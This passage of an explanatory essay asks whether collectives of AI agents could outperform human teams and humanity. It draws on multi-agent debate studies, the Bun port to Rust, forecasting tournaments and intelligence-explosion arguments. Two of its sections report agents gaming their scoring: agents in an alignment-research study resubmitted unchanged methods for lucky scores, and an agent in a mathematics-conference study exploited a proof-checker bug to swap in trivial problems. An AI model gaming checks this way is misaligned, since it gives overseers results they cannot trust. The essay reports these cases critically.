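Combining different models helps somewhat. When Bertalanič and Fortuna built debating teams from equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, the ceiling rose from 1.18 to 1.86 independent agents on the academic questions, from 1.24 to 1.80 on the science questions and from 1.74 to 2.85 on the word problems. No other change they tested raised the ceiling under debate, but even a very large mixed team is still equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. The three models probably learned from much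 of the same text, which would explain why they often agree.

A more varied team isn't necessarily more accurate. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that the centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

Most of the models in the debate experiments were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. The largest open model had 32 billion, and its copies were more redundant than those of the 7-billion version on all three tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, showed a similar pattern, but the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested only on its own. Strong models agree partly because they are often right, and a team that already has the right answer gains nothing from more votes. The agents also had identical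 roles and no tools. An agent that can run a program or search a database brings in evidence that its copies don't have, so these ceilings may be too low for teams of such agents.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models and models with 70 and 72 billion weights. One to eight copies of a model, each with a different personality and area of expertise, discussed a question for three rounds. Small models didn't reliably do better in groups. With the large models, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the group grew, and large groups reduced accuracy most on tasks that required logical reasoning.

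To check whether long conversations caused this pattern, Li and colleagues added filler so that every group had the same amount of text to read, and the pattern remained. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. Each score comes from only 51 answers (17 questions asked three times), so the rise is six more correct answers and the fall is four fewer. These results support the idea that groups can be too large, but they are too noisy to show which size is best.

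### Two million agents without a plan

MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. Nobody assigns them tasks or requires them to reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether a very large group becomes more capable than its members without any organisation. They added agents of their own that looked like ordinary users and posted three kinds of task:

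| Task | Posts without a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an expert-level exam question together | 98.4% of 2,158 | Discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions |
| Solve a school mathematics problem whose facts are spread over several comments | 90.3% of 103 | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Continue a sequence of numbers | 70% of 50 | 6 of 17 comments continued it correctly |

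GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many MoltBook agents use, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions when they worked alone. The network therefore did far worse than a single copy of either model.

Most of that gap comes from questions that received no comments. Only 35 exam questions received any. The discussions as a whole reached the right answer to three of these, and at least one comment contained the right answer to four. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five of the same 35 correctly and Claude seven. With so few questions, the difference is weak evidence about how well agents reason together when they do engage. On the mathematics problems, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were correct, which suggests that agents can combine information.

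The discussions were also poor. On the exam questions, 76.5% of comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the post. Ordinary posts on the network had the same problem. Popular ones attracted more replies, but the replies rarely led to a conversation.

Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. This applies to groups that nobody has organised. A person who posts an exam question to two million strangers may not get an answer either. The conclusion shouldn't be extended to agents with a common goal and a reason to answer one another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, all worked on the same problem and wrote to one another.

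## How have groups of AI agents compared with human teams?

Step 5 of the argument compares machines with groups of people, so it isn't enough for a group of agents to beat a single agent. Direct contests between groups of agents and human teams are rare. In most cases the figure for human performance is an estimate or comes from people who worked under different rules.

### The port of Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust, another programming language, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs that has over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which required them to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust detects many such mistakes before a program runs.

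Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which would make the agents about 33 times as fast. No human team did the rewrite for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Three engineers would cost $600,000 if each cost $200,000 a year, so the agents would still have been cheaper if his time estimate were three times too high.

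Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents active at once. Each workflow was a loop in which some agents did a task and others reviewed the result. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for bugs and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, so a plausible explanation couldn't mislead them.

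The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, because agents working on the same copy of the code ran commands that undid one another's work. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw similar conflicts in their self-organised teams. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents then wrote the whole translation in about two days. None of it compiled, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program, so the agents spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

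Much of the remaining time went on getting Bun's tests to pass. The tests are in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on both versions. On Linux they make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner monitored the workflows, and when he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He accepted the translation once every test passed on all six platforms.

Later reports on the quality of the Rust version are mostly good. By July, Sumner had counted 19 new bugs in it, all since fixed, while it had fixed 128 old ones. One new bug came from a line that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside an "assert", but the Rust equivalent leaves that code out of the version that users get. That version therefore skipped a step that updated a list of files, although the developers' test version still ran it.

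Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy. Such wide use is good evidence that the program works but weaker evidence that people will find it easy to maintain. The agents kept closely to the structure of the original, which is partly why about 4% of the code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust can't check everything.

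The agents also had an unusually complete specification. Bun's developers had spent five years deciding what the program should do, and the old version and its tests recorded those decisions. The port shows that agents can translate a large program much faster than a small team probably could, but it isn't evidence that they could have designed Bun.

### The automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI agents with human competitors at finding training methods that reduce ten alignment failures. An alignment failure is behaviour that developers don't want from a model, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes.

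Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper, train a small model for about half an hour and send the model to a separate program for scoring. It would then post the result to a forum where the others could read and build on it. The agents never saw the test questions.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

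share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which discourages methods that do well on only one. A method with shares of 50% and 8% on two benchmarks scores √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%, and a method that doesn't improve the model on every benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

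For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact. Running the agents cost about $4 an hour each, or up to $960 for five agents over 48 hours, not counting the chips for training. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 each.

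Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise their methods repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the top score would typically be more than 2.5 standard deviations too high. With four methods, about the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one standard deviation too high.

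The agents' top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, so chance doesn't explain all of their success. It is still unknown whether the agents would beat researchers who could run experiments and revise their ideas.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas. These did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so the agents may not have needed that kind of guidance. But people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and every run began with a survey of earlier research. The scoring also needed some protection from cheating, which monitoring found in 2.4% of 1,601 agent records. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

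### Research without a score to raise

The same model did much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading AI conference.

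A main agent, which could delegate work to other agents, had six days to work on each question. It had $3,000 to spend on model use and a separate budget for experiments. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed servers and produced finished papers. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

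The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both reviewers recognised hypotheses close to their own first approaches, but the agents lacked the judgment to test those ideas properly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, without trying its other two candidates. The other tested a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that there was nothing to find, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

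The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers working for them raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and no draft passed the agents' own review process in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the nine-page limit despite explicit instructions.

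Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case AI reviews could help train better researchers. The evidence is weak, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. The human teams had worked for months, while the agents had six days. More time alone probably wouldn't have fixed the agents' papers, given how much of the budget they left unused. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

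### Forecasting against a crowd

Forecasting offers the clearest comparison between AI systems and groups of people. Both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers, and researchers can combine each side's forecasts into one.

The forecasting platform Metaculus combines forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, the middle value. If five people give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 90%, the median is 30%, while the mean is 37% because the 90% forecast raises it. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages everyone's probability distributions. Its public community forecast also gives recent predictions more weight, and has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

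Metaculus has run five tournaments that compare a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros. If an event happens, the bot team scores:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that each team gave to that outcome. Suppose the bots say 80% and the Pros say 70%. The bots gain 13 points if the event happens and lose 41 if it doesn't, so overconfidence is expensive. The average scores were:

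| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In spring 2026, ten Pros and ten bots answered 99 forecasting questions. On average, the bots gave the actual outcomes about 1% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms, compared with about 18% less a year earlier. The remaining gap could be due to chance. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

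The Pros were more clearly ahead as individuals. Metaculus found that nine of the ten outscored every bot. Pooling seems to have helped the bots. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Many of the leading bots used closely related OpenAI models, which probably made their errors similar and limited the benefit of pooling.

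AI systems did even better in the summer Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. The cup ended on 5 September 2026 with AI systems in first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup ranks entrants individually, so a bot can win without beating the combined forecast of all the people who entered. Those people also weren't necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such results "more like exhibition results".

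ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from that median. The top system, from Cassi AI, is a kind of collective in which several models make forecasts and another analyses their reasoning before producing the final forecast.

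However, the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how the superforecasters would compare on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human record. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

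Prediction markets, whose prices combine the bets of many traders, are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price on some questions. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably done better. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but his return was among the best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how typical systems perform. Market prices are also becoming a less purely human benchmark as more traders use AI.

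By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. The evidence is weaker for conditional questions, such as how a new policy would change the crime rate. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts thought they still trailed the top superforecasters.

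### Divisible work and cheap checking

The work in the successful cases was easy to divide. Agents could translate different files, train models with different methods or research different questions at the same time. They still needed some organisation, which people supplied in the Bun port and the alignment study. On MoltBook, where nobody gave the agents a common task, most of the test posts got no reply. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and coordinated for days without anyone asking them to.

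Checking the work also took little effort compared with doing it. A test suite or benchmark can check a result in minutes or hours without using an expert's time, just as a proof assistant does in mathematics. A forecast may take months to check, but developers can get faster feedback from past questions. They give a bot only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with the outcome, change its instructions and try again. A person can't practise repeatedly on the same question this way, because they would remember the outcome.

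In the two research projects, agents could easily run experiments in parallel. Deciding whether to abandon an approach was harder to divide among them, because it depended on everything the experiments had found so far. Checking the work was also difficult, because it required specialists who had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading AI companies is open-ended in this way and how much consists of raising a well-defined score.

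## Could a distributed machine system exceed what humanity can do together?

The contests with human teams test only the easiest version of step 5. Sumner's agents beat his own estimate for three engineers, and ten forecasting bots roughly matched ten Pros. A large organisation is a much stronger opponent, and humanity as a whole is stronger still. The amount of work that each can put into a problem gives a rough idea of the gaps:

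| Yardstick | Example | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Three engineers who translate a program in a year | 3 person-years |
| Large organisation | 30,000 experts who work on one problem for ten years | 300,000 person-years |
| Humanity as a whole | The world's roughly 9 million full-time researchers over ten years | 90 million person-years |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If an hour of an agent's work equalled an hour of a person's, the run would amount to at most 440 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year. That is far more than a team can supply, but about a seven-hundredth of what the organisation in the table can supply. The figure in the last row is also too low, because it counts only researchers. People also grow food, build houses and nurse the sick, and on the broadest reading of step 5 a machine collective would have to do all of this better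 too.

### Definitions of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter on these forms, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when more are added or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

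Step 5 is about collective superintelligence, for which Bostrom set a high standard. Leo and Pablo define it in *Collective superintelligence* as a system that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A cluster of SAT solvers of any size would fail this test because it does only one kind of work. If companies and scientific communities count as cognitive systems, a collective that merely beat expert teams would fail too.

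*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. In the report's example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

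Genewein and colleagues specify 2010 technology because people with newer technology could spend the ten years building an ASI and then ask it for the answer. The definition therefore compares machines with people who have computers and the internet but no modern AI. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people barely changes what it can do. They preferred the 2010 version, partly because people who work with AI might keep contributing for a long time. Neither test is practical, since each would occupy a workforce the size of a large corporation for years.

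### What makes human groups capable

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats organisations as an existing example of intelligence beyond any individual's. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. It also collects older experiments on small groups. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four solved logic problems more often than individuals did, partly because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. In a 1924 experiment, the average of many people's estimates of a weight was more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. But in a 1952 study of a game like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs, so the value of extra members depends on the task, as it does with AI agents.

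In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything, as some people are. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first of two studies a single "collective intelligence" factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. The factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

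Other psychologists have disputed this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed several of the studies in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in the same year that members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found the factor. How a group worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. Riedl's analysis is the largest, but one of its authors had originally proposed the factor.

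If Woolley is right, many copies of a strong AI model won't form a strong group unless they also work well together. If Bates and Gupta are right, the group's performance depends mostly on how good the model is.

These experiments involved a few people for a few hours, while humanity's largest achievements depend on things like specialisation and institutions, which such groups hardly use. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant book at hand. Prices lead thousands of bakers and shops to supply a city with about the right amount of bread, although nobody plans the total. Peer review and citations let scientists build on the work of people they have never met.

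The other major contribution is accumulated culture. People 30,000 years ago had brains much like ours but could not have built a telescope, because they lacked the knowledge, tools and specialists that later generations developed. Language models learn much of this culture from their training text, so they start with one of humanity's main advantages. They have less of humanity's other advantages, such as specialisation. Genewein and colleagues note that today's agents often differ only superficially, because they are the same model given different prompts, and that groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

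Human organisations also fall well short of what their members know. A commenter on the AI Impacts article argues that companies aren't superintelligent, because they often persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see. Share prices sometimes jump when a company finally dismisses its chief executive. A large organisation wastes much of its members' effort, so the second yardstick is easier to beat than its 300,000 person-years suggest.

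### The case for machines

The argument for a machine collective is strongest if each agent is as capable as a typical professional. Today's agents aren't, as their failures in long office tasks and open-ended research show. If they were, a million of them working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 44 million person-years of work a year, nearly five times as much as all the world's researchers. They could do the large organisation's 300,000 person-years of work in two and a half days.

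The million agents may also become affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Together, these trends increase effective computation roughly tenfold a year, or ten billion times in a decade. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed job would fall about fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years. The Navier–Stokes run, which would have cost about $22 million at retail prices, would then cost about $21. All three trends have lasted about a decade or longer, but none is certain to continue for another decade.

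More computation would also increase the advantages that machines already have over people. Genewein and colleagues list six:

- faster input and output
- faster thinking, through quicker steps or more parallel work
- larger working memory and better memorisation
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- exact copying, including everything an agent has learned and remembered
- direct sharing of experience, including averaged training updates between copies.

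Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. The collective route is the closest to step 5, because it doesn't require any agent to be more intelligent than a person. Agents might form automated companies under central direction, or trade with one another in markets. They suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would remove many layers of management.

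Reading speed gives a rough idea of how many layers of management an organization needs. If each human manager can follow the work of ten people, a firm of 30,000 needs five layers to connect everyone to the top. The server in the earlier example could read everything that about 290 agents write, so two layers would be enough for more than 80,000 agents. Having fewer layers would remove much of the delay and distortion that builds up as reports pass upwards. But reading a report is easier than deciding what to do about it, and an AI manager that is a copy of the agents it manages may overlook the same mistakes they do.

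The calculation of 44 million person-years assumes that output grows in proportion to hours worked. Amdahl's law, the small effective size of teams of copies, and the growing difficulty of research are reasons to doubt this.

### Diminishing returns to research

If the output of a research field grows as N^0.5, where N is the number of researchers, then 100 times as many researchers produce only 10 times the output. Output can lag behind effort because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, and because they usually make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

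To compare fields, economists can divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The result is an exponent, r, for the long run. If effort becomes 100 times as large and stays there, the technology eventually reaches 100^r times the level it would otherwise have had. Chips doubled in density about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which makes them about 3 million times as dense, while effort rose 18-fold:

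r = ln 3,000,000 / ln 18 ≈ 5

| Field | r | Eventual effect of 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole US economy | About 1/3 | 5 times |
| The example above | 1/2 | 10 times |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | About 1 | 100 times |
| Density of computer chips | About 5 | 10 billion times |

The figure for the US economy follows from estimates by Bloom and colleagues. The figure for AI comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The units differ, so the table doesn't show that chip research is fifteen times as worthwhile as other research. Doubling an economy's productivity doubles what it can produce, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make it twice as useful to most people.

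Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but think this may be only a minor obstacle. Training more human researchers takes years, while a company could run about 20 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This is an advantage in speed, but it doesn't change the exponent.

Diminishing returns also affect both sides, and would shrink a machine collective's lead over people but not reverse it. If output grows with the square root of work, five times as much work still produces about 2.2 times the output.

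### Experiments, construction and approval

Much research time is spent waiting for physical work to finish. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and writing and six of laboratory work and trials. Agents that did the thinking and writing instantly would shorten the project to six years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chemical reactions, moving heavy materials, and living things too complicated to simulate precisely. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, and a richer organisation can run more of them at once, though someone must first build the laboratories.

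Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, thinks the dependence on experiments may be deeper. He argues that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report suggests that a model trained on as much text, all of it written before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, and people also needed centuries of observation to reach the theory. If Lerchner is right, a machine collective could master existing science quickly but still have to add to it at the pace of experiments.

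Human approval can hold up even work that takes place entirely on computers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had these effects:

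| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits therefore became a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages where people still have to review code and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally at some stage, with AI output c and human effort h both starting at 1, the stage produces:

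output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code, c, without changing h raises output by 21%. Multiplying c by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of code would raise it by more than 26%.

They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but the total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

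The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Its count of releases also doesn't show how much each release contains. Its main limitation is that it describes people who work with AI, so it is weak evidence about a collective without people. Sumner removed most human review from the Bun port by giving each file two AI reviewers and running a very large set of tests. Agents needn't wait for a person when such tests exist, but without them, removing human review saves time and leaves more mistakes undetected.

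### Conflicting interests

More intelligence doesn't automatically help people act together. The world has about eight times as many people as in 1800, and they know far more, but they still overfish the seas. Each crew gains from a larger catch, while all the crews share the loss when the fish run out. Smarter captains might only run out of fish sooner, because what the crews lack is an enforceable agreement.

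As Sotala suggested, copies of one model might avoid this problem by sharing a goal. If this worked for a million agents, they would save much of what people spend on contracts, supervision and office politics.

Agents that work on the same task may need rules and referees, much as people do. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents then objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers thought the objecting agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

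Divided ownership could also keep machines from co-operating. Rival companies and governments run today's agents, and each wants its agents to serve its own interests. Machine collectives with different owners could compete for chips, customers or military advantage as readily as their owners do. All the machines would share a goal only if one owner controlled nearly all the computing power, or if the owners had already worked out how to co-operate with each other.

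### People use machines too

The people who own a machine collective can have it do anything it is capable of. If they are free to stand back whenever their involvement would slow it down, people with machines can always achieve at least as much as machines alone. On this reading, step 5 is almost impossible to satisfy unless people lose control of the machines or insist on taking part where they aren't helpful.

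A more useful question is how much people still add. For some years after Deep Blue, a chess player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs. Under the stricter DeepMind test, the same would have to be true in every field. Mathematics hasn't reached that point, given how much Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But OpenAI's single-prompt manuscripts suggest that people already contribute little to solving some problems.

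Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep contributing a great deal. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people are powerful because of their tools rather than their brains, and that AI is another such tool. They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

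The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only just. In spring 2026 the bot team was statistically level with the Pros, after clearly trailing them a year earlier. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to contradicting the other prediction. The AI raised more money than professional canvassers did, but giving away part of a £1 bonus barely counts as acting against one's interests.

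The comparison with electricity is reasonable for companies that fit AI into existing work, and the small rise in software releases supports it. It applies less well to organisations built from AI agents from the start, because they have no existing practices to change. Genewein and colleagues regard "normal technology" as one possible outcome, but they think it would take a strong assumption to expect hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers to make a negligible difference.

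### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

The remaining argument for step 5 is that machines could improve themselves until they pass every yardstick. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "any man however clever" in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

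The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates this from a "speed explosion". Suppose that AI designers need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Physical limits would eventually stop the process, as Chalmers acknowledges. The sum also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If later doublings take more, the pace depends on whether the designers improve faster than the problems get harder. If each doubling needs 50% more thought than the last, the intervals still shrink by a quarter each time and add up to eight years. If each needs twice as much, doublings keep arriving every two years. If each needs three times as much, the intervals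 grow and progress slows.

Good's argument also wrongly compares the machine with one person. Modern computers and AI models are the work of companies with thousands of employees, which use chips and tools from many other companies. A machine could surpass any individual engineer and still be worse at designing machines than the industry that built it.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, made a similar objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain alone achieves little because most human ability lies in the tools, books and institutions around it. He also argued that civilisation already improves itself, but that its progress has been steady rather than explosive because each advance makes the next one harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the intelligence explosion, replied that human brains differ only modestly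 from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation, so improving the individual mind can matter enormously. Chollet's point about harder problems applies to both a single machine and a machine collective, but his point about isolated brains is weaker against a collective, which can have its own tools, records and division of labour.

Cunningham and colleagues turn that point into something researchers can measure. Their question is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, training computation and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, it would if:

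return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their central estimates imply the following chain:

1. Someone makes AI algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. This raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. Each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so research effort effectively rises by about 0.6%.
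4. With a return to research of 1, this eventually makes algorithms another 0.6% more efficient.

The next round adds 0.36%, and later rounds add less and less. The original 1% grows to about 2.5%, so the feedback amplifies progress without sustaining it. Progress would sustain itself only if each point on the index made research at least 15% more productive, instead of 9%.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and no other changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the current 9% already exceeds. If efficiency triples each year but research effort has been growing ninefold, the return is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 31%. OpenAI reported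 in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than before. The 9% is a rough calculation from productivity gains that engineers reported, and it has been rising. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and agents.

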